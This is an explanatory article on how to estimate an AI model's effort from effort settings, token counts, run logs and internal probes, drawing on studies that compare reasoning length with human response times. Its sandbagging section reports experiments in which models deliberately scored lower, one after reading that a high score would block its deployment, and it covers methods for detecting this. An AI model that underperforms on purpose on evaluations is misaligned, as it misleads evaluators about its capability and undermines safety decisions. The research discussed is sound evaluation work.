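# Measuring how much effort an AI model put into a task

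## What effort means for a language model

A language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. Its effort on a task is how much of its ability it applies in a given run. Nobody can observe effort directly, so developers, customers and researchers infer it from the answer, the bill and sometimes a record of the steps in between. A measurable quantity used to estimate effort is called a proxy.

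An ordinary failure shows the difficulty. A programmer asks a model to repair a fault in a billing program. The model changes one file, reports that the repair is complete and stops. The fault remains, because a second file needed the same change and the model never opened it. At least five explanations fit:

- The model lacked the ability. It could not have worked out that the two files were connected, however long it ran.
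- The programmer, or a default, had set the model to a low level of effort.
- The run reached the limit on how much text the model could generate.
- Training had taught the model to stop as soon as an answer looks finished.
- The model could have made the repair and held back on purpose.

Lydia Hallie, who works on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, offers users a rule of thumb for such cases in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026). When the model gives a wrong answer, Hallie suggests asking, "did it not try hard enough, or did it not know enough?" If it skipped a file or didn't run a test, it probably put in too little effort, and the remedy is a higher effort setting. If it had all the relevant context, made a full attempt and was still wrong, the task is probably beyond its ability and calls for a stronger model. Hallie presents this as a starting point, and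 it does not cover the last two explanations on the list.

Evaluators want a better way to judge a model's effort because a low score on a test of dangerous abilities may not show the most the model can do. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, warns that developers may then release the model with too few safeguards. Users want one because they pay for reasoning that they usually cannot inspect. Regulators who are considering tying legal duties to the amount of computation a model uses need to know what that amount indicates.

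### How a model produces an answer

Language models work on tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. Software splits the prompt into tokens and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The model computes the probability of each token in that vocabulary coming next, and the software picks one of the likely ones and adds it to the end of the text. The model then runs again on the longer text. In Hallie's example, the model runs 200 times to produce a 200-token response.

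A language model produces each token with a forward pass, in which numbers representing the text go through a stack of layers. Each layer combines these numbers with the model's weights, the billions of values set during training, and outputs new numbers called activations. The weights stay the same from one request to the next, but the activations change with the text, so traces of what a model did on a particular task can be found only in its activations and the tokens it wrote. The number of layers is usually fixed too, so a model gets more computation for a hard problem mainly by writing more tokens.

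Developers train reasoning models to make use of this by writing out their working, in what are called reasoning tokens, before the final answer. The programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) explains in *What Is Reasoning* that, in models whose weights anyone can download, the working is ordinary text that the model writes into a separate channel, which software then diverts away from the user. OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, says a response usually uses anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. It hides their text but reports their number and charges for them as output.

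### Settings, budgets and agents

Most reasoning models come with an effort setting. OpenAI's runs from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" to "max", though few of its models accept every level. The setting is closer to an instruction than to a direct control on computation. Ronacher found that in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, it is a line of text in the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the user's message) that reads "Reasoning: low". The model learns to follow this line during training. Anthropic's *Effort* describes the company's own control as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and it applies to everything the model writes, including visible answers.

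An effort level therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of thinking across models. Anthropic warns that the same level produces different amounts of thinking in Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The default level can also change. Anthropic's Opus models defaulted to "high" until Claude Opus 5.5, which defaults to "medium", so a tester who leaves the setting blank and moves from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 lowers the effort by one level.

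Token budgets limit a run more directly. Some are hard caps. When a response reaches OpenAI's limit, generation ends, and if the model was still reasoning, the customer pays for the tokens but gets no answer. Others are advisory, such as the one described in Anthropic's *Task budgets*. The server inserts a running count of the remaining tokens into the model's input, and the model paces its work accordingly. An advisory budget can change the model's behaviour long before it runs out. For example, a model given 20,000 tokens for a coding job of several hours may decline the job, drastically reduce its scope or stop early with a partial result.

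The coding job in that example is work for an agent, a model that runs in a loop. It calls a tool, such as a file reader, a search engine or a program that executes code, receives the result as new text, and continues until it ends the task. The run log is the record of its messages, tool calls and tool results. The effort setting affects an agent's actions as well as its reasoning. Claude models make fewer tool calls at lower levels, and Anthropic notes that Claude Haiku 5.5, its small and fast model, is more likely at "low" to skip a search or a check, or to stop early, when it works from a long agent prompt. A low effort setting could be why the agent never opened the file in the billing program.

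### Four things that share a name

People use the word "effort" for four different quantities, and much confusion comes from measuring one and drawing conclusions about another.

Resources allowed are the effort setting, token budget, tools and time that the person running the model permits. Resources spent are the tokens, tool calls, seconds or money that the run consumed. Money spent has to be measured from the run itself, not inferred from listed prices. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites a comparison of models in which the one with the lower listed price per token cost more in roughly a third of 336 cases.

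Computation contributes to an answer if the answer would have been different without it. An invoice doesn't show how much of the computation contributed. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), which compares models' reasoning with human thinking, calls the token count "a coarse proxy" for the amount of computation but uses it because it is the standard measure in the field.

The last sense of effort is performance relative to capability. Capability is the best result a model can reach on a task when properly prompted, equipped and trained to show what it can do. The shortfall is the gap between that and the result of a given run. If a model capable of 80% on a test scores 60%, its shortfall is 20 points. This sense is the closest to the everyday one and the hardest to measure, because capability is an estimate. Luck aside, a model's true capability is at least as high as the best result testers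 have obtained, and may be higher.

An experiment shows that the four can diverge. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on mathematics, science and agent tasks, changing only the effort setting for each model. One model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, has a setting that switches reasoning off. To compare costs fairly, they looked at tasks that the model solved at every level.

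| Sense of "effort" | Reasoning set to "none" | Reasoning set to "low" |
|---|---|---|
| Resources allowed | No reasoning | Some reasoning |
| Resources spent | 21.5 model calls per task, 4.58 times the cost of "low" | 5.4 model calls per task |
| Computation that contributed | Not measured | Not measured |
| Performance relative to capability | Solved, no shortfall | Solved, no shortfall |

With reasoning off, the agent took many more steps, and the model had to reprocess the run's growing history at each one. This raised the charge for input from $0.0021 to $0.0258 a task, an increase far larger than the saving on reasoning. The "low" runs show more effort when ranked by setting, the "none" runs show more when ranked by spending, and the two are level when ranked by result.

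Results are also uneven at the top of the effort scale. When Sun and colleagues moved GPT-5.6-sol from "high" to "xhigh" on 89 tasks in a computer terminal, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73. The drop doesn't prove that extra reasoning did harm, because each task ran only once per level and repeated runs on another benchmark produced such reversals about as often as chance would. But these reversals are a good reason not to treat a single failure at a high setting as the limit of the model's ability.

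A good result does not show that a model used high effort. Anthropic tells its users that a frontier model at low or medium effort often outperforms an older model at high or maximum effort.

### Could not, or stopped

Researchers can disagree about whether there is a shortfall, even when nobody suspects the model of hiding anything. The best-known dispute concerns the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so each added disk roughly doubles its length.

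*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that reasoning models began to fail at the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with seven or eight disks, and takes this as a limit of their reasoning. Its main evidence is that the models typically made their first mistake at around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight disks, well before any limit on output length. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) attributes the same failures to models cutting their answers short. Some had written that they were abbreviating the list of moves "to avoid making this too long".

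A lack of room does not easily explain an illegal move at position 40, so the first paper is more convincing about hard limits. But a model that expects a long and tedious answer may also work less carefully from the start, and the resulting error would look the same. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) therefore had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the puzzle in stages, so that no single answer had to be long. If length were the only obstacle, the failures should then disappear. The method matters more here than the puzzle, because finding the cause of a failure requires changing the conditions and running the task again.

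### Sandbagging and its look-alikes

Sandbagging is when a model deliberately does worse on an evaluation than it could. A workable reading of "deliberately" is that the model's score would change if the consequences of a good score changed but the questions stayed the same. This reading makes no assumption about whether the model is conscious.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of this line of research, describes two early demonstrations of sandbagging. In the work that introduced the term, the system prompt told a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might reveal dangerous information. The model complied, although it answered correctly under other instructions. In the other, a model with the goal of advancing mathematics read that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of the questions right. It scored lower than it did without that warning, and wrote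 in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Both experiments show that models can sandbag. But because the experimenters gave the model an instruction to do so in one case and a motive in the other, neither experiment shows how often a model would sandbag unprompted.

Definitions of sandbagging differ on whether the model must have already shown the ability it is suppressing. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) defines sandbagging as the suppression of "demonstrated capability", which makes the charge easier to check but leaves out the case that worries evaluators most, an ability the model has never shown. According to *Propensities Please* (2026), sandbagging is hard to detect because it must be measured against a capability that may be unknown.

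Poor elicitation, which is the tester's fault, produces the same low score. Elicitation means prompting, equipping or training a model so that it shows its full capability, and a tester who switches reasoning off or provides no tools has not done this. Readers of published results often cannot tell whether the tester did. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited academic papers that evaluate language models and found that only 21.2% of the full-text articles evaluating a reasoning model stated whether reasoning was on or off.

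Learned corner-cutting comes from training. If the scoring rewards answers that look complete and never checks whether the model ran the tests, the model can learn to skip them, and it will do so whatever the score is used for. The line between this and sandbagging is not always clear. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) points out that training a model not to refuse openly may teach it to give poor answers instead. The paper classes this as sandbagging that developers instil by mistake. Under the definition used here, it is a learned habit until someone shows that the model's behaviour depends on the consequences of the score.

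Some researchers also apply the word outside evaluations. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes a model that hides a dangerous ability on a test from one that holds back on work such as security review or safety research. Such work usually has no answer key, so a human reviewer or a weaker model must judge whether it was thorough.

No single quantity shows which of these has happened. Suppose the billing repair used 900 reasoning tokens and comparable repairs use 4,000. The low count could result from a low setting, a shrinking budget, a habit of stopping early or a decision to fail. It could also result from inability, if the model did not recognise that anything was left to do. A high count would not rule out a decision to fail either, because in the mathematics experiment part of the reasoning was spent arguing for underperforming. Counts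 measure how much of something a run contained, so they cannot establish intent. That requires comparing runs under different conditions, and even these comparisons can mislead, as in Taylor and colleagues' exercise, where the testers at first flagged all three of the innocent models they examined.

### Four questions to ask of a proxy

A proxy can still be useful without revealing intent. How useful depends on the answers to four questions.

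1. Does it rise when the task demands more? At a fixed setting, a measure of effort should be higher on a hard task than on an easy one. OpenAI describes its models as adapting in this way. Sun and colleagues add a complication: on tasks that a model solved at every level, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, so a large reading may reflect the setting more than the task.

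2. Does changing it change the result? A quantity can follow difficulty closely and play no part in producing the answer. The test is to hold everything else still and vary that one thing over repeated runs. *The Price of Thinking* shows how much "everything else" covers, down to the date of the run and whether the user left the effort setting blank.

3. Can someone inflate or suppress it without changing the work? Ronacher reports that some older models, with reasoning switched off, wrote their working into a command-line tool and discarded the output. A count of reasoning tokens would have read zero while the reasoning went on.

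4. Who has the access to measure it? Activations are open only to those who hold the weights, which for most leading models means the developer. Whoever operates an agent can keep its run log. Customers of a closed model receive a number of reasoning tokens without the text behind it and have to take that number on trust, which is why Sun and colleagues argue that providers should make reasoning charges verifiable.

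## Whether reasoning length follows the difficulty of the task

The number of reasoning tokens is the easiest proxy for effort to obtain, because providers already report it. To check whether it rises with the difficulty of a task, researchers need a measure of difficulty that does not come from the model. Many have used the time people take to solve the same problem.

### Tokens and human response times

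The best case for token counts is *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, which Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT published in PNAS in November 2025. They gave volunteers and reasoning models the same problems, timed the volunteers to the millisecond and counted the models' reasoning tokens. They did not time the models because, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains, a model's running time depends more on the hardware than on the problem.

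There were seven kinds of problem: arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, checks on whether statements are consistent, chains of comparisons (A is taller than B, B is taller than C), intuitive judgements about short everyday scenes, and ARC puzzles. In an ARC puzzle, the solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The main model was DeepSeek-R1, whose weights anyone can download, and five other open models gave similar results.

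The team measured agreement with correlations, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. Within a single kind of problem, the correlation between people's times and DeepSeek-R1's token counts averaged about 0.57, so token counts accounted for roughly a third of the variation in how long people took. When the team averaged the times and token counts for each of the seven kinds of problem, the correlation between those averages was about 0.97.

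The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems, mainly because averaging removes all the scatter among individual problems and leaves only a contrast between very different tasks. Chance is a smaller concern, since even with seven points a conventional 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to above 0.99. Arithmetic took the least work for both people and models, and ARC took the most. A person has to fill in an ARC grid cell by cell and a model has to write it out, so almost any quantity that grows with the size of a problem would put the two tasks in that order. An evaluator usually needs to know whether a run was short for its particular problem, rather than which tasks take longer, and only the 0.57 is relevant to that.

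Even the correlation within a task can arise simply because long questions take longer to read. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, removed this effect. In the study, 120 volunteers each read pairs of observations and chose the better of two explanations for each pair. In one item, Alec works at a Renaissance fair, and later the performers "had to make it seem like part of the act". The possible explanations were that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or that Alec's phone rang during a performance. Arthur chose this kind of problem because its form doesn't show how hard it is. With syllogisms, a model could have learned which forms usually call for long answers and write more on those without any real search.

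Question length correlated with response time at 0.67. After controlling for question length, the correlation between tokens and response times ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 across seven reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model that Arthur told to think step by step, reached 0.20, and the difference from DeepSeek-R1's 0.33 could be due to chance. Reasoning length follows difficulty moderately here, but it is unclear whether training for reasoning causes this.

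A single run is also a noisy measurement. When Arthur let the answers of GPT-OSS-20B, the smaller of OpenAI's two open models, vary from run to run and averaged 25 runs per problem, the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55. The estimate took 19 runs to settle. An evaluator with one run of one problem therefore has much weaker information than the published correlations suggest.

The pattern reaches beyond puzzles. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) found it in content moderation, where models reasoned for longer about the cases that people took longer to decide. But there are exceptions:

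- *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) compared tokens with response times on 50 items built from invented words. The two rose together for OpenAI's o4-mini, but the models as a group showed no general match.
- Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, found that o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 used more tokens on pairings that go against common stereotypes, much as people take longer over them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the reverse on race and gender.
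- DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 300 more reasoning tokens when asked to square a number than when asked to add numbers and then square the result, according to The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones*. It was less accurate on the combined task.

*Critical Thinking* (2025) offers a partial explanation, based on tests with artificial problems. The researchers varied the number of steps the model had to keep track of and the number of states the system could be in. The reasoning length that gave the best chance of a correct answer grew with the number of steps but not with the number of states. If that holds more widely, token counts would track how many steps a problem takes to work through, but would be a poor measure of difficulty when a problem is hard because it needs one good idea or an obscure fact.

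### Three objections and the replies

PNAS published three critical letters in 2026, each with a reply from de Varda and colleagues. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* summarises the exchange.

The first objection came from Dujmović, who used an analogy between a bird and a car to argue that two systems can behave alike without working alike. De Varda and colleagues agreed, but replied that they were reporting a regularity worth explaining, which may arise because people and models face the same problems with limited resources. This objection is the least damaging one for measuring effort, because a proxy for a model's effort has to track what the model does, whether or not a human brain does it the same way.

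Vankov and colleagues tested whether writing more reasoning tokens causes a model to do better, as it should if those tokens represent useful effort. They changed the effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B and found almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. They also found long reasoning on trivial questions such as 2 + 2. They concluded that the model had learned to be wordy in certain patterns and was not adjusting its computation to the problem.

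In reply, de Varda and colleagues broke arithmetic down into features known to slow people, such as carrying a digit or adding a third number, and showed that these features also lengthen a model's reasoning. Fixed wordiness would not produce this effect. The accuracy result is also weaker than it looks, because extra reasoning can't raise a score that is already perfect. Han-yu Wang (2026) reanalysed the MIT team's data in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* but left out the arithmetic problems because every reasoning model had solved all of them. A fair test of Vankov's objection needs problems that the model sometimes gets wrong.

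Hu's letter raised a different doubt, that the visible reasoning might help set up the text that follows without recording the computation that produces the answer. De Varda and colleagues answered that reasoning need not be a faithful record for its length to be informative, just as people's response times can be reliable when their accounts of their own thinking are not. This defends the correlation, but it is weaker support for using token counts to measure effort, because if the words need not reflect the work, some of them may be padding. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes research in which many reasoning steps barely affected the answer.

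### What the effort setting changes

In May 2026 Yueqing Hu and Tianhong Wang extended Vankov's experiment in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*. They ran both GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high effort on six of the seven original tasks, leaving out ARC, to test whether the effort setting changed the match with human response times.

They began with a manipulation check, a test of whether the experiment changed what it was meant to change, and found that it mostly had not. On both kinds of arithmetic, the models used about as many tokens at high effort as at low. The gap between high and low effort was larger on tasks that already drew longer reasoning, but it was still small compared with the differences between tasks.

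The correlations with people also hardly changed with the effort setting. Within tasks, they ranged from 0.24 to 0.91. Across the six tasks, they were 0.893 at low effort, 0.887 at medium and 0.892 at high. Hu and Wang computed Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results favoured "no change" over "some change" by a factor of about 2.4, below their threshold of 3 for moderate evidence.

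Their third test repeated the four arithmetic comparisons from the reply to Vankov: addition with subtraction, sums without carrying with sums that required it, two numbers with three, and one digit with two. Repeating these across two formats, two models and three settings gave 48 comparisons. The models used more tokens on the harder version in 47 of them. Carrying reliably slowed people when the problems were written in digits but not when they were written in words, and GPT-OSS-120B showed the same difference.

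Hu and Wang conclude that training fixes how a model divides its reasoning among problems, and that the effort setting only caps the total. The arithmetic result is good evidence for the first claim, and so is an earlier finding they cite. When developers trained smaller models to imitate the written reasoning of larger ones, the smaller models still reasoned at length, but the average correlation between reasoning length and the time people took fell from 0.64 to 0.34. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that reasoning length tracks difficulty as well in a model trained by imitation as in the model it imitates.

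The correlation's stability across settings is weaker evidence. As the paper notes, an unchanged correlation means little if the manipulation failed, and it did fail on arithmetic. For the same reason, the 48 comparisons are closer to 16 comparisons each made three times than to 48 independent ones.

GPT-OSS also fits badly with the idea of a ceiling, which would cut off long reasoning and leave short reasoning unchanged. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company trained the models to reason for longer, on average, at higher levels. The level is set by a short phrase in the system prompt that states no maximum.

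In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) trained a simple classifier to guess GPT-OSS's effort setting from the opening of its reasoning. Given the first 64 tokens, the classifier was right 70% of the time, compared with about a third for random guessing among the three levels. A limit that took effect only thousands of tokens later could not explain this, so the setting changes how the model approaches the problem from the start.

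Even when a prompt states a token limit, a model may not stay within it. Carlon and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, graduate-level science questions and told it how many tokens it could use. As they varied the limit from 512 to 16,384 tokens, the typical length of its reasoning went only from about 3,740 tokens to 3,925. The model stayed within the 512-token limit 1.9% of the time.

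On other tasks, the effort setting greatly changes reasoning length. *BiasTrace* (2026) reports that on questions designed to reveal social bias, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 24 reasoning tokens at low effort, where it often wrote none, and 86 at medium. On medical questions, *Medmarks* (2026) found that higher settings on the GPT-OSS models tended to produce more reasoning and better results. *Exstill* (2026) cites DeepSeek figures that show a similar effect in its V4.1-Flash model, which has a numerical effort setting. Raising the setting from 25 to 100 increased the average answer length on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, from 4,600 tokens to 11,400. Across eight reasoning benchmarks, the average score rose from 67.1% to 76.3%.

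These results can most likely be reconciled if the effort setting affects whether a model continues when it could reasonably stop. A model has little left to do after adding two two-digit numbers, but on a competition problem it can try a second method, check its first answer, or make another attempt. *K2-V2* (2025), which presents an open model with three trained effort levels, fits this account. It reports that answer length was fairly constant at low and medium effort but varied widely at high effort. The model's developers take this as a sign that it can adjust to difficulty when told to think at length. If they are right, token counts are most informative about the problem at a high setting, while a short run at a low setting may reflect little more than the instruction.

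The effort setting also changes what a given token count means. Carlon and colleagues ran GPT-OSS on the same question at two settings, cut off the high-effort run at the token count where the lower-effort run had stopped, and made it answer. The lower-effort answers were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate. When they compared all runs at 512 tokens instead, most of the advantage came from cases where the lower-effort run had already finished. High-effort runs could be more accurate than lower-effort ones when allowed to finish. A 500-token response may therefore be complete at "low" but only just begun at "high", so comparisons of token counts between runs need to hold the setting fixed.

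### Long attempts that fail

All of these comparisons test whether harder problems draw more reasoning, but not what a model does once it has run into difficulty. A June 2026 paper by Han-yu Wang separates the two. Registering difficulty means spending longer on harder problems than on easier ones. Allocating further work means then deciding whether to persist, change course or stop. For example, two students may both slow down at the hardest question in an exam, but then one moves on while the other writes three pages and still gets it wrong.

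To tell these apart, Wang compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem, which removes the effect of differences in difficulty between problems. The data covered six reasoning models and came from the MIT release and the human experiments behind it. The table gives the length of successful attempts relative to failed ones, measured in seconds for people and in reasoning tokens for models.

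| Task | People | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| ARC puzzles | 27% longer | 24% shorter |
| Intuitive judgements | 11% longer (could be chance) | 28% shorter |
| Chains of comparisons | 52% longer | 36% longer |

On ARC puzzles, people who solved a problem had spent longer on it than people who failed, whereas models reasoned longer when they failed. The models' reasoning length still followed difficulty to some extent, since it was modestly longer on the puzzles that took people longer.

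Some people who failed on the grids gave up early, while others worked hard. Among their failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits and the slowest quarter had 79. The models' failed attempts differed from their successes in content as well as length. On ARC, the failed attempts contained more hedging words such as "wait" and "actually", even when Wang compared reasoning of similar length. On the comparison task, they contained more repetition.

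The comparison task is the only one in the table where the models' successful attempts were longer than their failed ones. This result is fragile, because it reversed when Wang analysed people and models together on the problems they shared. In that joint analysis, the estimate of how long a problem should take comes mostly from the human data, which are far more plentiful. Each model made only five to eight errors on this task, too few to tell which analysis is right.

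The findings on the other two tasks are also limited. The data contain one attempt per model per problem, so Wang was comparing different models on the same problem. This doesn't show whether one model, run many times on the same problem, reasons for longer on the runs that fail.

Wang explains the difference with a rule from research on decision-making. It is worth continuing as long as

E[V(s<sub>t+1</sub>) − V(s<sub>t</sub>) | s<sub>t</sub>] > κ

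where s<sub>t</sub> is the state of the work after t steps, V is the value of stopping there and giving the best answer so far, E is the expected value, and κ is the cost of one more step. Difficulty appears nowhere in the rule. What matters is whether another step is likely to help, what a better answer is worth, and how much the step costs. A person who sees no way forward stops. A model may carry on because it overestimates the chance of progress, or because its training rewarded long reasoning for its own sake.

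To distinguish between these explanations, Wang proposes randomly assigning token budgets to repeated runs of the same model on the same problem. If accuracy rises with the budget, the long failures result from a policy that improves accuracy on average. If accuracy levels off while the reasoning keeps growing, the extra tokens contribute little.

Other studies find the same link between length and error but don't separate its causes. *Medmarks* reports that the GPT-OSS models used more tokens on medical questions they got wrong. It attributes this to harder questions prompting more reasoning, and warns against concluding that reasoning causes mistakes. *How AI agents search* found that agents looking up information tended to leave shorter records when they answered correctly, though the effect was small and did not hold for every system.

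Failed runs are therefore normally long, and the length of one doesn't show that the model made good use of its ability. A failed run much shorter than other runs on the same problem is less common and deserves a second look, though its length alone cannot establish intent.

### When reasoning gets shorter on harder problems

*The Illusion of Thinking*, Apple's puzzle study of June 2025, reported the best-known case in which token counts stop following difficulty. The researchers gave reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, four kinds of puzzle in increasing sizes. The models reasoned for longer as the puzzles grew, until they got close to the size at which they began to fail almost every time. Their reasoning then became shorter, even though most of their token budget was unused. Developers have long since replaced these models, so the result is now mainly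 of historical interest. The dispute over what it meant is still useful, because a falling token count can have several causes.

Apple's researchers saw a limit in the models themselves, which put in less effort when a puzzle required more. Training could produce this pattern if long reasoning on very hard problems was rarely rewarded, but the token counts alone can't confirm this.

The limit on output, which critics pointed to, can explain failures on the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles, but not those at seven or eight disks. If each move takes about ten tokens to write, a solution for eight disks needs roughly 2,550 of the 64,000 tokens available. The list of moves alone would not exceed the budget until 13 disks, which require 8,191 moves.

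A refusal to write out every move is more plausible, because some models said that they were abbreviating. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* tested this by asking for a short program that would print the moves. Models wrote correct programs for 15 disks in under 5,000 tokens. This suggests that they knew the method and that their short reasoning was a sensible response to a tedious request. However, when Apple's researchers put the method in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same size. Writing a correct program shows that a model knows the procedure, but not that it can carry out hundreds of steps without a mistake.

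Later work reached different conclusions for different puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, and the model still went wrong at around eight disks, so long answers were not the only obstacle. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of characters must cross in a small boat under certain rules. The larger versions in Apple's study had no solution, but the study marked models wrong for failing to find one. On solvable versions, models succeeded with more than 100 pairs.

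The river-crossing error affects how to interpret token counts as well as scores. A model that stops early on an impossible puzzle has not put in too little effort, but its token count looks the same as that of a model that stops early on a puzzle it could have solved. A low count can also mean that the problem was easy. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator needs to know whether the problem can be solved and how the same model performs on slightly easier versions of it.

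## Tokens without work, and work without tokens

A count of reasoning tokens measures effort only if the tokens contribute to the answer and contain the work that produced it. Either condition can fail, because models keep writing after they have settled on an answer and solve some problems without writing any reasoning.

### Reasoning after the answer is settled

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies "performative reasoning", text that reads like deliberation although the model is already confident of its final answer. A reader cannot detect this from the text alone, so the paper compares the text with two other ways of finding out what the model would answer.

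They gave DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B multiple-choice questions with four options. The easier set, MMLU-Redux, covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall. The harder set, GPQA-Diamond, has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. At successive points in the reasoning, the team tried to predict the model's eventual answer, whether right or wrong, by three methods:

- A probe, a small classifier, read the model's activations up to that point. Probes that looked at a single token did little better than chance, so the team used one that learns which of the earlier tokens to weigh most.
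- In forced early answering, the team cut the reasoning off, told the model to choose at once, and recorded the probability it gave to each option.
- A text monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the same unfinished reasoning and named the answer it pointed to, or replied "N/A" if it did not yet point to one.

On the easy questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the first step, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On the hard questions, all three started near chance and improved gradually.

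Boppana and colleagues divided each run into 5% steps and measured how fast each method's accuracy rose. They then took the difference between the monitor's rate and the rate of each other method. A difference near 0 means that the written reasoning and the model's internal answer progressed at about the same rate.

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
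| DeepSeek-R1, easy | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, hard | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, easy | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, hard | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The figure of 0.417 is a difference between two slopes, so it does not mean that 42% of the tokens were wasted. The value could also be near zero while the probe stayed a constant distance ahead of the monitor. Part of the early gap may arise because the monitor could abstain and the probe could not. The contrast between easy and hard questions is more trustworthy than any single value. It is much stronger for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS-120B, whose figure for hard questions is still about half its figure for easy ones.

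One easy question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". From the first step, the probe gave option B a probability of more than 90%. DeepSeek-R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. A customer would have paid for all of those tokens, although the probe's confidence never changed.

The probe can also end a run early, once its confidence reaches a set threshold. Boppana and colleagues report that this saves up to 80% of tokens on the easy questions and 30% on the hard ones, with similar accuracy. The saving depends on the threshold and on how much accuracy the user will give up. When DeepSeek-R1 stopped at 95% confidence on the easy questions, it kept 97% of its original accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. On the hard questions, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of the accuracy and halved the number of tokens. The small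 loss of accuracy suggests that some of the later text was useful.

### Backtracking and real doubt

Reasoning models often write "wait" or go back to an option they had rejected. If this were only a stylistic habit, it should be as common when the model is sure of its answer as when it is not. Boppana and colleagues tested this on 522 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to easy questions. In 215 of them, the probe's confidence started at 90% or higher and never dropped below that. These responses contained 0.020 changes of direction (backtracking, sudden realisations or reconsiderations) per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest.

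In one of the less confident responses, the model had to predict the output of a line of Python 3 code. It first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38 the model's text brought up the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another option.

So backtracking is some evidence that the model found a question difficult. The paper's summary says that backtracking occurs "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, but a ratio of about two to one doesn't support that. The team also couldn't match individual moments of backtracking to individual shifts. DeepSeek-R1's reconsiderations on easy questions tended to follow a shift in the probe, while GPT-OSS-120B's changes of direction tended to come before one, and both patterns changed with the size of the window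 the team searched. An evaluator can use the amount of backtracking to judge a whole response, but not to find the sentence where the model's belief shifted.

### How training makes answers longer

Some of the excess length comes from training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train R1, has the model answer the same question several times and compares the answers with one another. Leaving out the terms that keep each update small, it maximises

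J = (1/G) Σ<sub>i</sub> (1/L<sub>i</sub>) Σ<sub>t</sub> ρ<sub>i,t</sub> A<sub>i</sub>, with A<sub>i</sub> = (R<sub>i</sub> − mean(R)) / sd(R)

where G is the number of answers in the group, L<sub>i</sub> is the length of answer i in tokens, and R<sub>i</sub> is its score. A<sub>i</sub>, the advantage, is how far that score lies above or below the group's average, in standard deviations. ρ<sub>i,t</sub> is the probability that the updated model gives to token t, divided by the probability it had when the model wrote the answer.

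In 2025 Zichen Liu and colleagues pointed out, in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, that the factor 1/L<sub>i</sub> creates a bias. Suppose a model answers a question four times. Two answers are right and score 1, and two are wrong and score 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If one wrong answer is 500 tokens long and the other 2,000, each token gets a weight of −1/500 in the short one and −1/2,000 in the long one. Training therefore discourages each token in the long wrong answer only a quarter as strongly. Among right answers, the bias favours shorter ones.

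Over many updates, wrong answers tend to grow longer without getting better. Liu and colleagues removed the division by length and by the standard deviation, and found that this largely stopped the growth without reducing accuracy.

This bias can make answer length a misleading measure of effort. A model gets hard problems wrong more often than easy ones, so a rule that lengthens wrong answers also lengthens answers to hard problems, which can look like extra effort. The bias may be one cause of the long failed attempts that Wang found on ARC puzzles. Developers of closed models rarely publish their training objectives, so outsiders cannot tell how much it affects those models.

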